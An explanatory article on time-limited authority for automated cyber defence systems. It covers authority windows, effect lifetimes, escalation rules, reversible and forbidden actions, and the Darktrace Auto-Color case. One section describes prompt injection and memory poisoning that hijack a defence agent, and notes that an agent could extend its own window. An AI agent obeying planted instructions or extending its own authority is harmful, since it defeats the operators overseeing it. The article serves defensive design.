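# Time limits on automated cyber defence: autonomous action that lapses unless a person renews it

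## What a time limit on automated defence is

Automated cyber defence is software that detects an attack on a computer network and acts against it before a person has looked at the alert. It may cut a machine off from the network, block traffic from an address or disable a user's account. It is used because it is fast, but it also acts on false positives (alerts triggered by harmless activity), so it can lock out an employee or take down a service.

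A time limit is one proposal for governing automated cyber defence software. The software may act alone for a fixed period, after which it may no longer do so unless an authorised person extends the period.

### One alert, from detection to containment

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Suppose at 02:10 a program on a sales manager's laptop starts copying stored passwords and connecting to file servers the laptop has never used. Security software on the laptop detects the pattern and raises an alert. Incidents usually begin this way. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of practitioners for the training organisation SANS, Crowley (2026) found that alerts from such endpoint software trigger a response in 86% of teams, more than any other source.

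The alert goes to a central platform that collects logs from laptops, servers, firewalls and login systems and searches them for suspicious combinations. This is called a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. In this case, the platform might show that someone logged in to the manager's account from another country ten minutes earlier. An analyst then has to judge whether the alert is real (triage), work out how far the intruder has got (investigation) and stop the attack from spreading (containment). Containment here most likely means isolating the laptop, so that it stays switched on but can reach only the security team's tools on the network. Cleaning up and restoring the laptop come afterwards.

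Nobody may be available to make the judgement at 02:10, and daytime staff may have too many judgements to make. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load on an enterprise at more than 3,000 alerts a day and reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

Software can take over part of this work in two different ways. The older one is the playbook, a script that sets out which actions follow which events. Playbooks run on a platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives isolating the source of an event as a typical playbook action and adds that such actions complement human responders without replacing them. A playbook for the laptop might isolate the machine and open a ticket if the endpoint software reports password theft at high severity and the machine is a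 laptop, not a server. The same conditions always produce the same action. A playbook this simple is enough for an automated response, which is a defensive action that software takes without a person approving it first.

An AI agent has more discretion. It can read the logs, connect the foreign login with the password theft, and choose among several permitted responses: isolate the laptop, disable the account, block one connection, or keep watching. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes agents from automation by this discretion. A playbook executes a response that a person chose in advance, while an agent selects from a range of responses that a person approved. Under the paper's definition, neither a rule-based isolation script nor a SOAR platform that waits for confirmation is agentic.

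That distinction matters for predicting what a system will do, but it matters less to the sales manager, who cannot work either way. A time limit can apply to a script as well as to an agent.

### The proposal of July 2026

Yazdinejad and colleagues, writing about power grids and other critical infrastructure, start from what they call the governance latency gap, which arises wherever safe operation requires action faster than the human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures that existing rules assume. A grid may need to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds, while authorising that step takes minutes or longer. A person who must approve the action will be too late, and a regulator who later asks who made the decision may find that nobody did at the time. Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that people must decide before deployment what the system may do, instead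 of approving its actions as they happen.

An autonomy envelope is a document in which the operator declares what the system may do without approval. It has four parts. The list of allowed actions covers responses such as isolating part of a network, rerouting control traffic, slowing traffic down, or deception (feeding the intruder false targets). The list of forbidden assets and effects covers what the system must not alter by itself without emergency authority. On a power grid, these include the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Duration limits set how long the system may act on its own. Safe failure states are the modes the system falls back to if its sensors fail, its constraints break or its confidence drops. Together, the first two parts are close to what a security team would call its action limits, the written list of what the system may do alone,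 to which assets and to how many.

The paper describes the duration limit in a single line: "bounded time windows for autonomous action unless renewed by a human." Autonomy is temporary by default and continues only if a person acts to extend it. The paper does not specify who may renew it, how often, or on what evidence. It also does not specify what happens, when the window closes, to a machine that the system has already isolated.

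### The escalation rule

Time comes up again in the paper's second mechanism, the escalation threshold, which specifies when the system must turn to a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues state it as a rule with four conditions:

$$\text{if } t > T \ \text{ or } \ \text{confidence} < \tau_C \ \text{ or } \ \text{risk} > \tau_R \ \text{ or } \ \text{externality} > \tau_X, \ \text{ then escalate and restrict actions.}$$

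- *Elapsed time.* $t$ is how long the system has been acting alone and $T$ is the longest it may do so. The paper does not fix the moment at which $t$ starts. It could be the first alert, the first action or the last renewal, and the three give different limits.
- *Confidence.* This is the system's score for how sure it is of its own assessment. It is the only condition that bites when the number is low. If the operator sets $\tau_C$ at 0.9 and the system scores the laptop's behaviour at 0.8, a person has to look.
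- *Risk.* The authors suggest measuring this by the estimated impact on the system, such as an unbalanced load on the grid or a disruption of service, and comparing it with a tolerance that operators and regulators have set beforehand.
- *Externality.* This is the effect on outsiders: a neighbouring operator, a shared connection, a network under someone else's administration. Blocking an address that belongs to a supplier would count, and isolating one's own laptop mostly would not.

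Because "or" joins the conditions, any one of them is enough. A system that is nearly certain and taking low-risk actions inside its own network must still refer to a person once $T$ has passed. A drop in confidence can also end its autonomy after thirty seconds, long before $T$ has passed. When a threshold is crossed, the system either requests authorisation or switches to a safe mode with reduced authority.

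Unlike the other three conditions, the time condition does not depend on the defending system having assessed the situation correctly. Confidence, risk and externality are typically estimates that the system or its tools produce, and they can be wrong in the same way as the action they are meant to check.

The time limit is also the least developed of the four thresholds. The paper gives no value for $T$ and no method for choosing one. Its advice on calibration mentions anomaly scores, estimated impact and risk tolerance, which help set the other thresholds but not this one. None of the specific triggers it lists (effects on external domains, shared operators, a widening block, deception, approaching safety margins) involves time. The paper also lists deception both as an example of an action the system may take alone and as a trigger for calling a person. The rule is a useful template, but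 before adopting it an operator would have to choose a value for $T$ and decide how to treat deception.

### Three clocks

"A four-hour limit" in a security product or policy can mean at least three things, which differ in what happens when nobody responds, as the laptop example shows.

The authority window is the period during which the system may start new defensive actions without approval. Say the head of the SOC lets the system isolate laptops by itself from 22:00 to 06:00, when no analyst is on shift. At 02:10 it isolates the sales manager's laptop. Nobody extends the window, so it closes at 06:00. At 06:20 a second laptop starts copying passwords, and it stays connected until a person approves its isolation. The first laptop remains isolated, because closing the window doesn't reverse earlier actions unless someone has specified otherwise.

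The effect lifetime is how long one action stays in force before it ends automatically. If the isolation at 02:10 has a lifetime of four hours, the laptop rejoins the network at 06:10, whether or not anyone has examined it. The effect lifetime is independent of the authority window. If the head of the SOC had extended the authority window until noon, the laptop would still reconnect at 06:10, and the system would be authorised to isolate it again if the copying resumed.

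A timeout on a request for approval differs from a time limit because the system has no authority to isolate anything on its own. At 02:10 it sends a request to the phone of the on-call analyst, who is asleep, and the request expires at 02:25. If silence counts as refusal, the laptop and whoever is using it stay on the network. If silence counts as consent, the system isolates the laptop at 02:25, so the timeout has given it the authority to act. This second setting is the reverse of a time limit as Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term, in which the system loses authority when no person is there to renew it.

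Their duration limit reads most naturally as an authority window. The escalation rule supports this reading, because it restricts further action and does not mention undoing what the system has already done. But a reader could take "time windows for autonomous action" to mean that each action expires. If a team configured its tools that way, isolated laptops would reconnect in the morning with the intruder's program still on them. The opposite mistake, setting an authority window but no effect lifetime, can leave a wrongly isolated machine cut off until someone notices.

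Renewal is a recorded decision by an authorised person to extend an authority window or an effect lifetime. A lapse occurs when nobody renews in time. The expiry rule determines whether the system then undoes the action, keeps it but starts no new ones, or asks for approval for each action from then on. An accountable person must hold the named role with the power to grant, renew or withdraw the authority, and must answer for its use.

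### What a time limit is not

The oldest safeguard is to require a person to approve every action the software recommends. Nothing happens to the laptop until the analyst wakes up. With a time limit, the software can act at 02:10 without approval, but the action lapses at the end of the window unless a person renews it.

A stop control lets a person halt the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London include "directability", the ability of human operators to redirect or terminate the system, among their requirements for autonomous cyber defence. A system with only a stop control keeps acting if nobody intervenes, whereas one with a time limit loses its authority unless a person renews it. The two controls also differ when communications fail. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes agents for vehicles and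 other platforms and assumes that malware has cut or faked the link to the remote operators. A stop command may never reach such an agent, but a time limit run by an onboard clock still expires. A renewal may never reach it either, in which case the agent can do less to defend the platform while the attack continues.

An audit examines what the system did after it has acted. CSET and the Turing Institute list it separately, as the ability to log the agent's decisions and its reasons so that people can review them even when the actions came too fast to follow. Security teams already rely heavily on this kind of check. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, a survey of 536 security and IT professionals, reports that 52% validate their AI tools by periodic review and 49% by reviewing incidents afterwards. A quarterly review may well find that the system has been isolating sales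 laptops for no good reason, but the laptops stay isolated and the system keeps its authority unless someone acts on the findings. Audit records still matter for renewal, because a person who extends the window without seeing what the system did during the last one has little basis for the decision.

### How far AI agents act alone in late 2026

Organisations routinely use scripted responses, but it is less clear how much discretion they have given to AI. An earlier survey by CSET and the Turing Institute found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, though it counted only systems that put together and carry out their own courses of action. By July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues had described a middle stage of adaptive tools that respond to context within tight constraints, but they still called fully agentic defence "largely conceptual or early stage".

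The SANS surveys show more activity than that phrase suggests. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response, and 7% of those already using AI for security call their deployment fully autonomous, which the survey defines as running with very little oversight. Both figures should be discounted somewhat because every respondent's organisation was already adopting AI or planning to, the answers are self-descriptions, and "fully autonomous" could just as easily refer to sorting log entries as to isolating machines. Much of the use also seems informal. In Crowley's survey of SOC staff, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the team's workflow.

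AI is used more widely than it is trusted. Only 37% of Bromiley's respondents were confident in AI making incident response decisions without a person involved, and only 30% were confident in AI confirming that a threat is real. Every justified isolation depends on that confirmation. The share reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, probably in part because more people were using it.

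Governments are planning for much more autonomy. In July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, set out a national programme called Cyber Shield. It would pair "red" AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The July plan gave no timeline, although Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported in May that GCHQ's director wanted the capability working within five years.

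The UK government's own trials focus on finding vulnerabilities. Its *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot in which frontier models looked for vulnerabilities in public code. Their findings still had to go through the existing process for prioritising, reviewing and patching.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that Cyber Shield's agents are to work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. A time limit would be one such parameter, but neither Computer Weekly nor The Record mentions a limit on how long an agent may act before a person has to renew its authority.

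## The case for a time limit, and the case against

A time limit weakens the defence whenever it expires during an attack, as when the second laptop starts copying passwords at 06:20 and the system can no longer isolate it. The arguments for accepting this drawback concern unnoticed mistakes, outdated permissions, hijacked systems and accountability, and some are stronger than others.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

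The simplest argument for a time limit is that a wrong action ends even if nobody notices it. Suppose a false positive leads the system to block a supplier's address at 02:30. Orders from that address stop arriving, and weeks may pass before anyone connects the missing orders with a firewall rule. If the block has an effect lifetime of four hours, it ends at 06:30.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out how much autonomy AI should have in building, defending and testing software. Under its proposal, a machine may block a source or slow down a session without approval, provided that the action expires automatically and rate limits apply.

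The argument for a time limit requires an effect lifetime, because closing an authority window leaves the block in place. The argument is also weaker for bigger mistakes, because people notice them sooner. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the rules for self-driving cars to autonomous cyber defence and works through a false positive on a critical application server. An agent sees mass renaming of files, takes it for ransomware, cuts the server off, ends its sessions and freezes the account the server's software runs under. The renaming is an approved migration, and a customer-facing service goes down. Customers would complain long before a four-hour limit expired, so expiry would add little. If the migration were still running when the limit expired, the agent might well isolate the server again.

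### Permissions that go stale

A person who grants authority relies on the evidence available that day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorisation decay" to describe what happens when authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The task may finish, the user's instructions may change, or a system may start to hold more sensitive data. For example, the head of the SOC lets the defence system isolate any machine on the sales network, and a week later the IT department moves the order-processing server onto that network. The unchanged permission now covers a machine the business cannot do without.

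A time limit caps how long an outdated permission stays in force. If a permission lasts $W$ hours and the change that makes it outdated is equally likely to come at any moment in that window, the permission stays in force for $W/2$ hours after the change on average, and never longer than $W$. This holds only if the person renewing it checks what has changed, because renewing without checking extends the outdated permission for another window.

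Surapani and colleagues consider expiry only a partial remedy. A permission can outlast its task, or it can run out halfway through, and then someone has to approve it again without a clear picture of its original purpose. An action that was valid as the first step of a task may also be invalid as the fiftieth. Besides the expiry date, they would track other things, including the life of the task, the last policy check and the number of times the agent has used the permission.

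### A hijacked defender

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as logs or emails, and the agent follows them. An intruder might plant a log entry that leads the agent to isolate the finance server. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of a hijack depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how sophisticated the planted text is. If an agent may act alone only from 22:00 to 06:00, an attacker who hijacks it during the other sixteen hours of the day cannot make it act without a person's approval.

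This does reduce exposure, but it does little inside the window, where a hijacked agent can do most of its damage in the first minute. It also works only if the agent can't extend its own window, so the limit has to run in software outside the agent's control. A hijack can also outlast the lapse. Surapani and colleagues describe attacks on an agent's stored memory, in which the agent treats a planted entry as trusted context in a later session. The person who opens the next window at 22:00 would then hand authority back to a compromised agent.

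### A name on the record

Renewal routinely links an agent's actions to a person, because each extension carries the approver's name and the time. Many organisations lack such a link. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

A renewal record settles only part of the question of who is responsible for a wrongful isolation. Kang and colleagues note that the deploying organisation, the SOC supervisor, the AI vendor, the playbook supplier and the cloud provider may all share responsibility. The record shows who let the system act at the time, but not whether the vendor's model was faulty.

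Ghanem adds that accountability also affects decisions before they are made, because people decide differently when they expect to have to justify themselves. But a permission without an expiry date can also name the person who approved it, although that person may since have left the company. Renewal keeps the name current. It cannot show that the person renewing gave the matter any thought.

The most dependable of these benefits is that a time limit ends mistakes nobody has noticed, because this works even if no one is paying attention. How much the limit helps with stale permissions and accountability depends on how carefully a person decides whether to renew.

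### A clock does not count machines

The most obvious objection to a time limit is that harm does not accumulate at a steady rate. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops and its software can isolate 50 of them a second. A faulty detection rule could take them all offline in 100 seconds. If each isolation lapses after four hours, the company loses 20,000 laptop-hours. Cutting the limit to one hour still leaves a loss of 5,000. Keeping the four-hour limit but allowing no more than 20 laptops to be isolated at any one time reduces the loss to 80.

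The objection is correct, and the answer is to limit number and scope as well as time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists expiry as one of six things a grant of authority should name, along with the resource, the allowed operation, the bounds on values, whether the agent may delegate, and any approval required. Kang and colleagues define the permitted scope by type of asset, period of time, sensitivity of data and kind of response. In their example for a company's SOC, the agent may isolate single machines outside production but may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation.

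The time limit in that example is a calendar, which lets the agent act during supervised normal operation and approved periods of low change, but not during maintenance, migrations or change freezes. If the operator had entered the migration in the calendar, the server would have stayed online, whereas a limit that expired after a set period could only have shortened the outage.

Limits on individual actions can also fail to limit their combined effect. Burak Oktenli, writing about military systems for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that an agent can string together hundreds of small, individually permissible decisions a minute, and that the harm comes from the sequence. A cap on how many laptops the system can isolate should therefore apply to the total across the window.

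### Supervision that comes too late

Oktenli also argues that people do not supervise a system they have no time to interrupt. An action that finishes before anyone can intervene "was, in practice, taken without authority", and the commander is left responsible for the result of a decision they did not make. A time limit does not meet this objection, because by the time the head of the SOC considers renewal at 06:00, the sales manager's laptop has already been isolated for almost four hours.

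The article proposes that the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive within a set time. Low-stakes, reversible actions can go ahead without authorisation. Defaulting to inaction makes sense for a missile strike but is less attractive for containment, because a compromised laptop stays connected to the file servers while the analyst is asleep.

Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance by setting an action envelope, which defines the kinds of action the machine may take at speed and the bounds on them. Everything inside the envelope must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes those actions immediately, and people audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the machine may not take them at all. Isolating a production machine falls inside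 the envelope only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. On this account, a person decided about the sales manager's laptop when setting the limits, before anyone knew which laptop it would be.

The reply is only as good as that person's foresight, and in the migration case nobody had foreseen the renaming. Kang and colleagues offer a way to see what remains unanswered. They treat the chance that a person could have intervened as something an operator can measure:

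$$P_{\text{int}} = \Pr(D \le \tau_O \mid s, t).$$

Here $D$ is the delay before a qualified person overrides the system, $\tau_O$ is the longest allowed delay, $s$ is the system's control state (advisory, reversible automatic, high-impact automatic or halted), and $t$ is the time. The operator estimates the probability from acknowledgement logs, on-call records and the availability of the override channel. It is close to zero at 02:10, when the only analyst is asleep, and might be 0.9 in the afternoon with a full shift.

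After an incident, this probability enters a score for how far the deploying organisation is accountable:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{outside the limits}] + \beta\,(1 - P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{due-care conditions violated}].$$

The operator's policy sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. For an action inside the limits, taken with due care, the first and last terms are zero and only $\beta(1 - P_{\text{int}})$ remains. An organisation that relies entirely on upstream decisions therefore still bears some accountability for an action that nobody could have stopped, which seems right. Putting an analyst on the night shift reduces this term, but shortening the window does not. Kang and colleagues have applied the score only to invented scenarios, so nobody yet knows how it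 would work on a real SOC's logs.

### Events instead of dates

Authority that ends at 06:00 ends at an arbitrary moment. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a paper on coding agents, ties temporary permissions to the work instead. For example, an agent that needs a second file to complete a change gets access to that file, then loses it when that part of the job is done. The equivalent for the sales manager's laptop would be to keep it isolated until someone has removed the intruder's program. If that took two hours, a four-hour limit would be too long, and if it took two days, the limit would be too short.

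Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, develops the idea furthest. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the agent's authority within it depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions. When a relevant change undermines some of the evidence, the software recalculates the authority, which may shrink and later recover. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent must take smaller positions, get human approval or only make recommendations, even though the agent hasn't changed. A defence agent could lose authority in the same way as soon as a migration began or its vendor updated the model.

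The weakness of this approach is that something has to notice the event. Shajari's recalculation starts from a detected or derived change, and the paper acknowledges that a written requirement gives no protection if the system cannot reliably observe it. In the migration case, the event was planned, approved and known to the organisation, but the information still did not reach the agent. An intruder who has corrupted the agent's inputs will be harder to notice. A time limit expires even if nothing is detected. Shajari's tests also cover only trading, with a simulated broker, so they give little indication of how often a SOC would miss the events that matter.

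Event triggers and time limits work better together. In Kang and colleagues' design, automatic containment falls back to advice when information about planned changes is missing or stale. Treating information as stale already puts a time limit on the evidence. An operator can use event triggers for the changes it can detect and a time limit for the rest.

### Attackers at machine speed

Some practitioners think any human step is a mistake. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that SOC teams are losing a war of attrition and that AI assistants that only advise add to their work. In Aubley's view, defenders can match attackers' speed only by letting AI detect and repair without waiting for approval at every step. The AI should investigate every detection where it occurs, search the affected machines and fix the problem in minutes instead of hours or days. Agents that reason about what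 they find would also save the team months of writing playbooks that may be obsolete by the time they are ready. Aubley accepts that outcomes "won't always be perfect" but thinks defenders will still be far better off. People would stay in charge of policy and critical systems.

Aubley is chief executive of Sevii and uses the article to argue for a category of product called autonomous defence and remediation, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The NCSC, which has no such product to sell, supports the premise about speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* quotes the NCSC as saying in July 2026 that attack activities which once took weeks can now take minutes. Computer Weekly reports that in the same month the NCSC envisaged Cyber Shield's agents defending systems "without necessarily needing human intervention".

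This is a strong argument against approving every action, but a much weaker one against a time limit, under which the system still isolates the first laptop at 02:10 without waiting for approval. The human step comes hours later and delays nothing unless the window has lapsed. A lapse during an attack does slow the response, so the size of this drawback depends on how often that happens. Aubley's own design is slower in one respect, because teams must approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems. He also complains that attackers have an average head start of 241 days, but delays of that length can hardly come from waiting for an analyst to approve a response.

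### The NCSC's warning to defenders

The NCSC has since published an opposing argument, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), written in September by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can tell clearly whether an exploit works. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the post as saying that a defender needs a budget to replace an old server, a time slot for patching, or approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

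*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports two difficulties in automating defence. The first is that defence often has no clear state of success, so an automated system lacks a signal of whether it has done well. The second is that defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the remote-access service that all staff depend on, whereas a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In his view, making autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

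Taken literally, this rules out a time limit, because the system would act for hours with nobody weighing its decisions. But Chismon's examples are patches and firewall rules, which can break a business function for everyone, while isolating one laptop affects one person. His post grades automation by reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, but not duration, and recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. A time limit helps mainly with reversibility, and only where expiry undoes the action, and it does not change how critical a server is or how predictable an agent is.

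The lack of a signal that the defence is working also complicates renewal. If the system took no action overnight, there may have been no attack, or it may have missed one. The head of the security operations centre has to decide at 06:00 whether to extend the period of autonomous action, and a log showing no action is weak evidence either way.

### Compared with the alternatives

The table compares a time limit with four other controls, on the assumption that the time limit includes both an authority window and an effect lifetime, after which the action is undone.

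| Control | Speed of first response | Longest unreviewed error | Staff effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Immediate inside the window; waits for a person after a lapse | At most the window plus one effect lifetime | One decision per window |
| Approval of each action | Waits for a person every time | None on paper; a careless approval can last until someone notices | One decision per action |
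| Standing limits without expiry | Immediate | Until someone notices or an audit finds it | Low after setup, plus audits |
| Withdrawal on a trigger event | Immediate until the trigger | No fixed maximum if the trigger fails | Building and maintaining detection of the events |
| Stop control | Immediate until someone uses it | Until someone notices and stops the system | Continuous watching, plus drills |

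The entry for a time limit adds the window in which the system may act to the lifetime of each action's effect, because the system can repeat a mistake until the window closes, and the effect of the last repetition then lasts its full lifetime. With an eight-hour window and a four-hour lifetime, the maximum is 12 hours. If effects don't expire, there is no maximum.

High alert volume undermines the safety of having a person approve each action. Fuchs reports 3,000 alerts a day for an enterprise. If one in a hundred called for containment, analysts would face 30 approvals a day, compared with three renewals for eight-hour windows. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions taken within well-defined limits will catch more errors than approving every action, because people who watch a usually reliable system stop checking it. Ghanem bases this prediction on earlier research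 into complacency and presents it as a hypothesis to test. Individual approval remains the better choice for actions that are rare, damaging and hard to undo.

Standing limits allow the fastest response over time because they never lapse, and they may be the only realistic option for a small team. Their weakness is that a permission or a block can stay in place after people forget about it. A team could keep the standing limits and give each action an effect lifetime, which would end unnoticed mistakes without requiring anyone to renew the system's authority.

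Trigger events and stop controls can withdraw authority before a time limit expires. Kang and colleagues would suspend a system's authority if a rehearsal of its undo procedure fails. They also want operators to have at least two independent ways to halt the system, and Ghanem wants drills that measure how long a halt takes. The NCSC has urged emergency shutdown for AI agents in general, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Neither control automatically stops actions already under way. Shajari describes an agent that queues a trade it is authorised to make. New evidence then lowers the agent's limit, but the trade still goes through unless the software checks the authorisation again at execution. Similarly, an isolation command queued just before a time limit expires could run after the authority has lapsed.

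A time limit suits an organisation if the actions it automates are reversible, it might otherwise overlook mistakes, and someone is reliably present to decide on renewal when the limit expires. If nobody is there, the system loses its authority to act whether or not the threat has passed. A team without reliable cover will be tempted to keep extending the limit until the permission is effectively permanent.

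## Choosing the actions and what happens when time runs out

An effect lifetime can end an action only if the system can reverse it. The security software reconnects the sales manager's laptop at 06:10 by sending the opposite of the command it sent at 02:10. If it had killed a program instead, it would have no opposite command to send. Before choosing a duration, a team has to decide which actions may run under a time limit and what the system should do with them when time runs out.

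### Actions that a timer can reverse

It helps to sort defensive actions into five classes by the kind of authority they need.

- *Read* covers queries of logs, tickets and mailboxes. A wrong query changes nothing, though it may expose sensitive data.
- *Write* covers changes that the system can reverse by itself, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or turning off a firewall rule.
- *Send* covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the system.
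- *Spend* covers money, cloud capacity and anything else with a budget.
- *Delete* covers removing something, or destroying a state that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

An effect lifetime is useful only for writes. Nobody can unsend an email or recover a spent budget when a timer runs out, and a query leaves nothing to undo. An authority window can cover all five classes because it doesn't depend on reversing anything. Some playbooks mix classes, so if one blocks a supplier's address and emails the supplier about it, only the block ends when the timer runs out.

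Teams are most likely to go wrong when deciding whether an action is a write or a delete. They can check by listing every change the action makes in the system it acts on, and asking whether the software could undo each change there with the authority it already has. If it couldn't undo even one, the action is a delete. Isolating a laptop is a write, because it only cuts the laptop's connections and the same product can restore them. Killing a process is a delete, because the operating system can start the program again but can't recover what the program held in memory. Purging mail is also a delete, because the messages can be restored only if somebody saved a copy beforehand.

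Quarantining a file resembles a write in that an administrator can restore the file, but only from a saved copy that the endpoint product deletes after a set number of days. If someone has misconfigured the store or the retention period has passed, the removal is permanent. Quarantine is a good safeguard against a mistaken removal, but a team shouldn't count on a timer to reverse one.

Two actions of the same class may need different decisions about whether the system can take them alone. Killing any process is a delete, because expiry can't restore the memory that is lost, so the team has to decide each case by what that memory might contain. Killing a stuck web server process loses very little, and a team might reasonably allow it at any hour, but killing a suspected intruder's program may destroy the only evidence of what the intruder did.

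The system can often do what is urgent by changing something, without deleting anything. It can turn a firewall rule off and leave an engineer to delete it, or isolate a laptop and leave the intruder's program running for an analyst to examine.

### When the undo command fails

Passing this test means that an undo command exists, but the command may not work. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the documentation for containment in its Defender security software, lists many complications. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation. A device that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach Defender's cloud service once isolated, so a release command sent through that service may not arrive. For isolated devices that stop responding, Microsoft provides a script that forces a release, but it works only on Windows and expires after three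 days.

Containment can also end early without anyone deciding to end it. On Linux, an administrator who adds or changes a rule in an isolated machine's own firewall releases the machine from isolation. Microsoft also warns that a script that regularly checks that all active employees have working accounts could re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack. A team that relies on an effect lifetime should therefore test the release on each type of machine it owns. It should also have the software check whether the containment is still in force before the lifetime ends, and whether the release worked afterwards.

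Even a release that works can come too late. An action is reversible if people or software can undo it faster than the harm from a mistake builds up, and that depends on the machine. Isolating the wrong laptop disrupts one person's work for a morning. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off every virtual machine it hosts. The same command undoes both, but only the laptop's isolation is reversible in this sense.

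Microsoft sets a similar limit on Defender, which can now isolate machines automatically during an attack. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an analysis for security teams, it does this only to end-user workstations. For critical machines such as domain controllers, which handle logins for a whole network, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic so that the machine can keep working.

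A team can write a similar boundary into its action limits. For example, the system might isolate up to five workstations per incident on a high-confidence detection, but need approval to isolate a sixth workstation or any server. A cautious team would require approval for every isolation at first, and let the system act alone only after a quarter in which the isolations proved accurate. Two false isolations in a quarter would be a reason to require approval again. Each isolation should alert an on-call person, and the help desk should be able to release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

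### Assets that stay off limits

Some assets should be off limits to autonomous action, however short the time limit. Yazdinejad and colleagues work through a hypothetical attack on an electrical substation. The defence system monitors the network through which operators control the grid and detects what look like malicious commands aimed at the protection relays. Within milliseconds, it isolates the affected network segments and blocks suspicious outside sources. It may not change the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches without human authorisation.

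Changing a relay setting would pass the test for a write, since the system could restore the old value. But the setting has to be right when a fault occurs. If a short circuit happens during the ten seconds the setting is wrong, the relay may leave a damaged line live, and restoring the setting afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. The harm depends on what else happens during the action, which the system can't control.

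Forbidden actions should therefore be a separate category. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule system that checks each response an automated defender plans before the defender carries it out. The operator's rules determine which actions the defender may take alone, which need a person's confirmation and which it must never take. Time limits should apply only to the actions it may take alone. Renewal should not unlock forbidden actions, or a tired manager could authorise changes to the relays while extending permission to isolate laptops.

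The expiry rule needs as much thought as the list of actions. At the substation, for example, isolating the network segment is permissible, but if a timer reconnects it while the intruder is still there, the malicious commands can reach the relays again.

### Undoing the action

If the system undoes its action when the time limit expires, a false positive does limited damage. The sales manager's laptop is back on the network at 06:10, before the working day starts. But if the alert was correct, the laptop reconnects with the intruder's program still on it.

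The system may detect the program again, but it can isolate the laptop a second time only if it still has authority. In the earlier example, the authority window closed at 06:00, ten minutes before the isolation ended, so the system could only raise an alert when the copying resumed. A team that chooses to undo actions should keep the authority window open for some time after the last effect lifetime ends, or at least let the system repeat a containment it has just released.

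One public case resembles this situation. *Auto-Color Backdoor* (Finn, 2025) describes an attack on a US chemicals company whose defence software came from Darktrace, Finn's employer. Early on 27 April 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in a server that was probably running SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business applications. The server downloaded a ZIP file and contacted the kind of domain that attackers use to test for weaknesses. Darktrace's software then restricted the server to its normal behaviour and connections for 30 minutes, while letting ordinary business traffic continue.

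The attacker kept sending requests, and the server downloaded seven files in total. About ten hours after the first activity, the server fetched and ran a script, then connected to an address associated with a platform for controlling hacked machines. The Auto-Color malware, a backdoor for Linux systems, arrived about 24 hours after the original exploit. Darktrace's analysts then extended all the earlier automatic restrictions for another 24 hours to give the customer time to investigate. The software blocked the malware's attempts to connect to its operators, and the malware stays mostly dormant without that connection.

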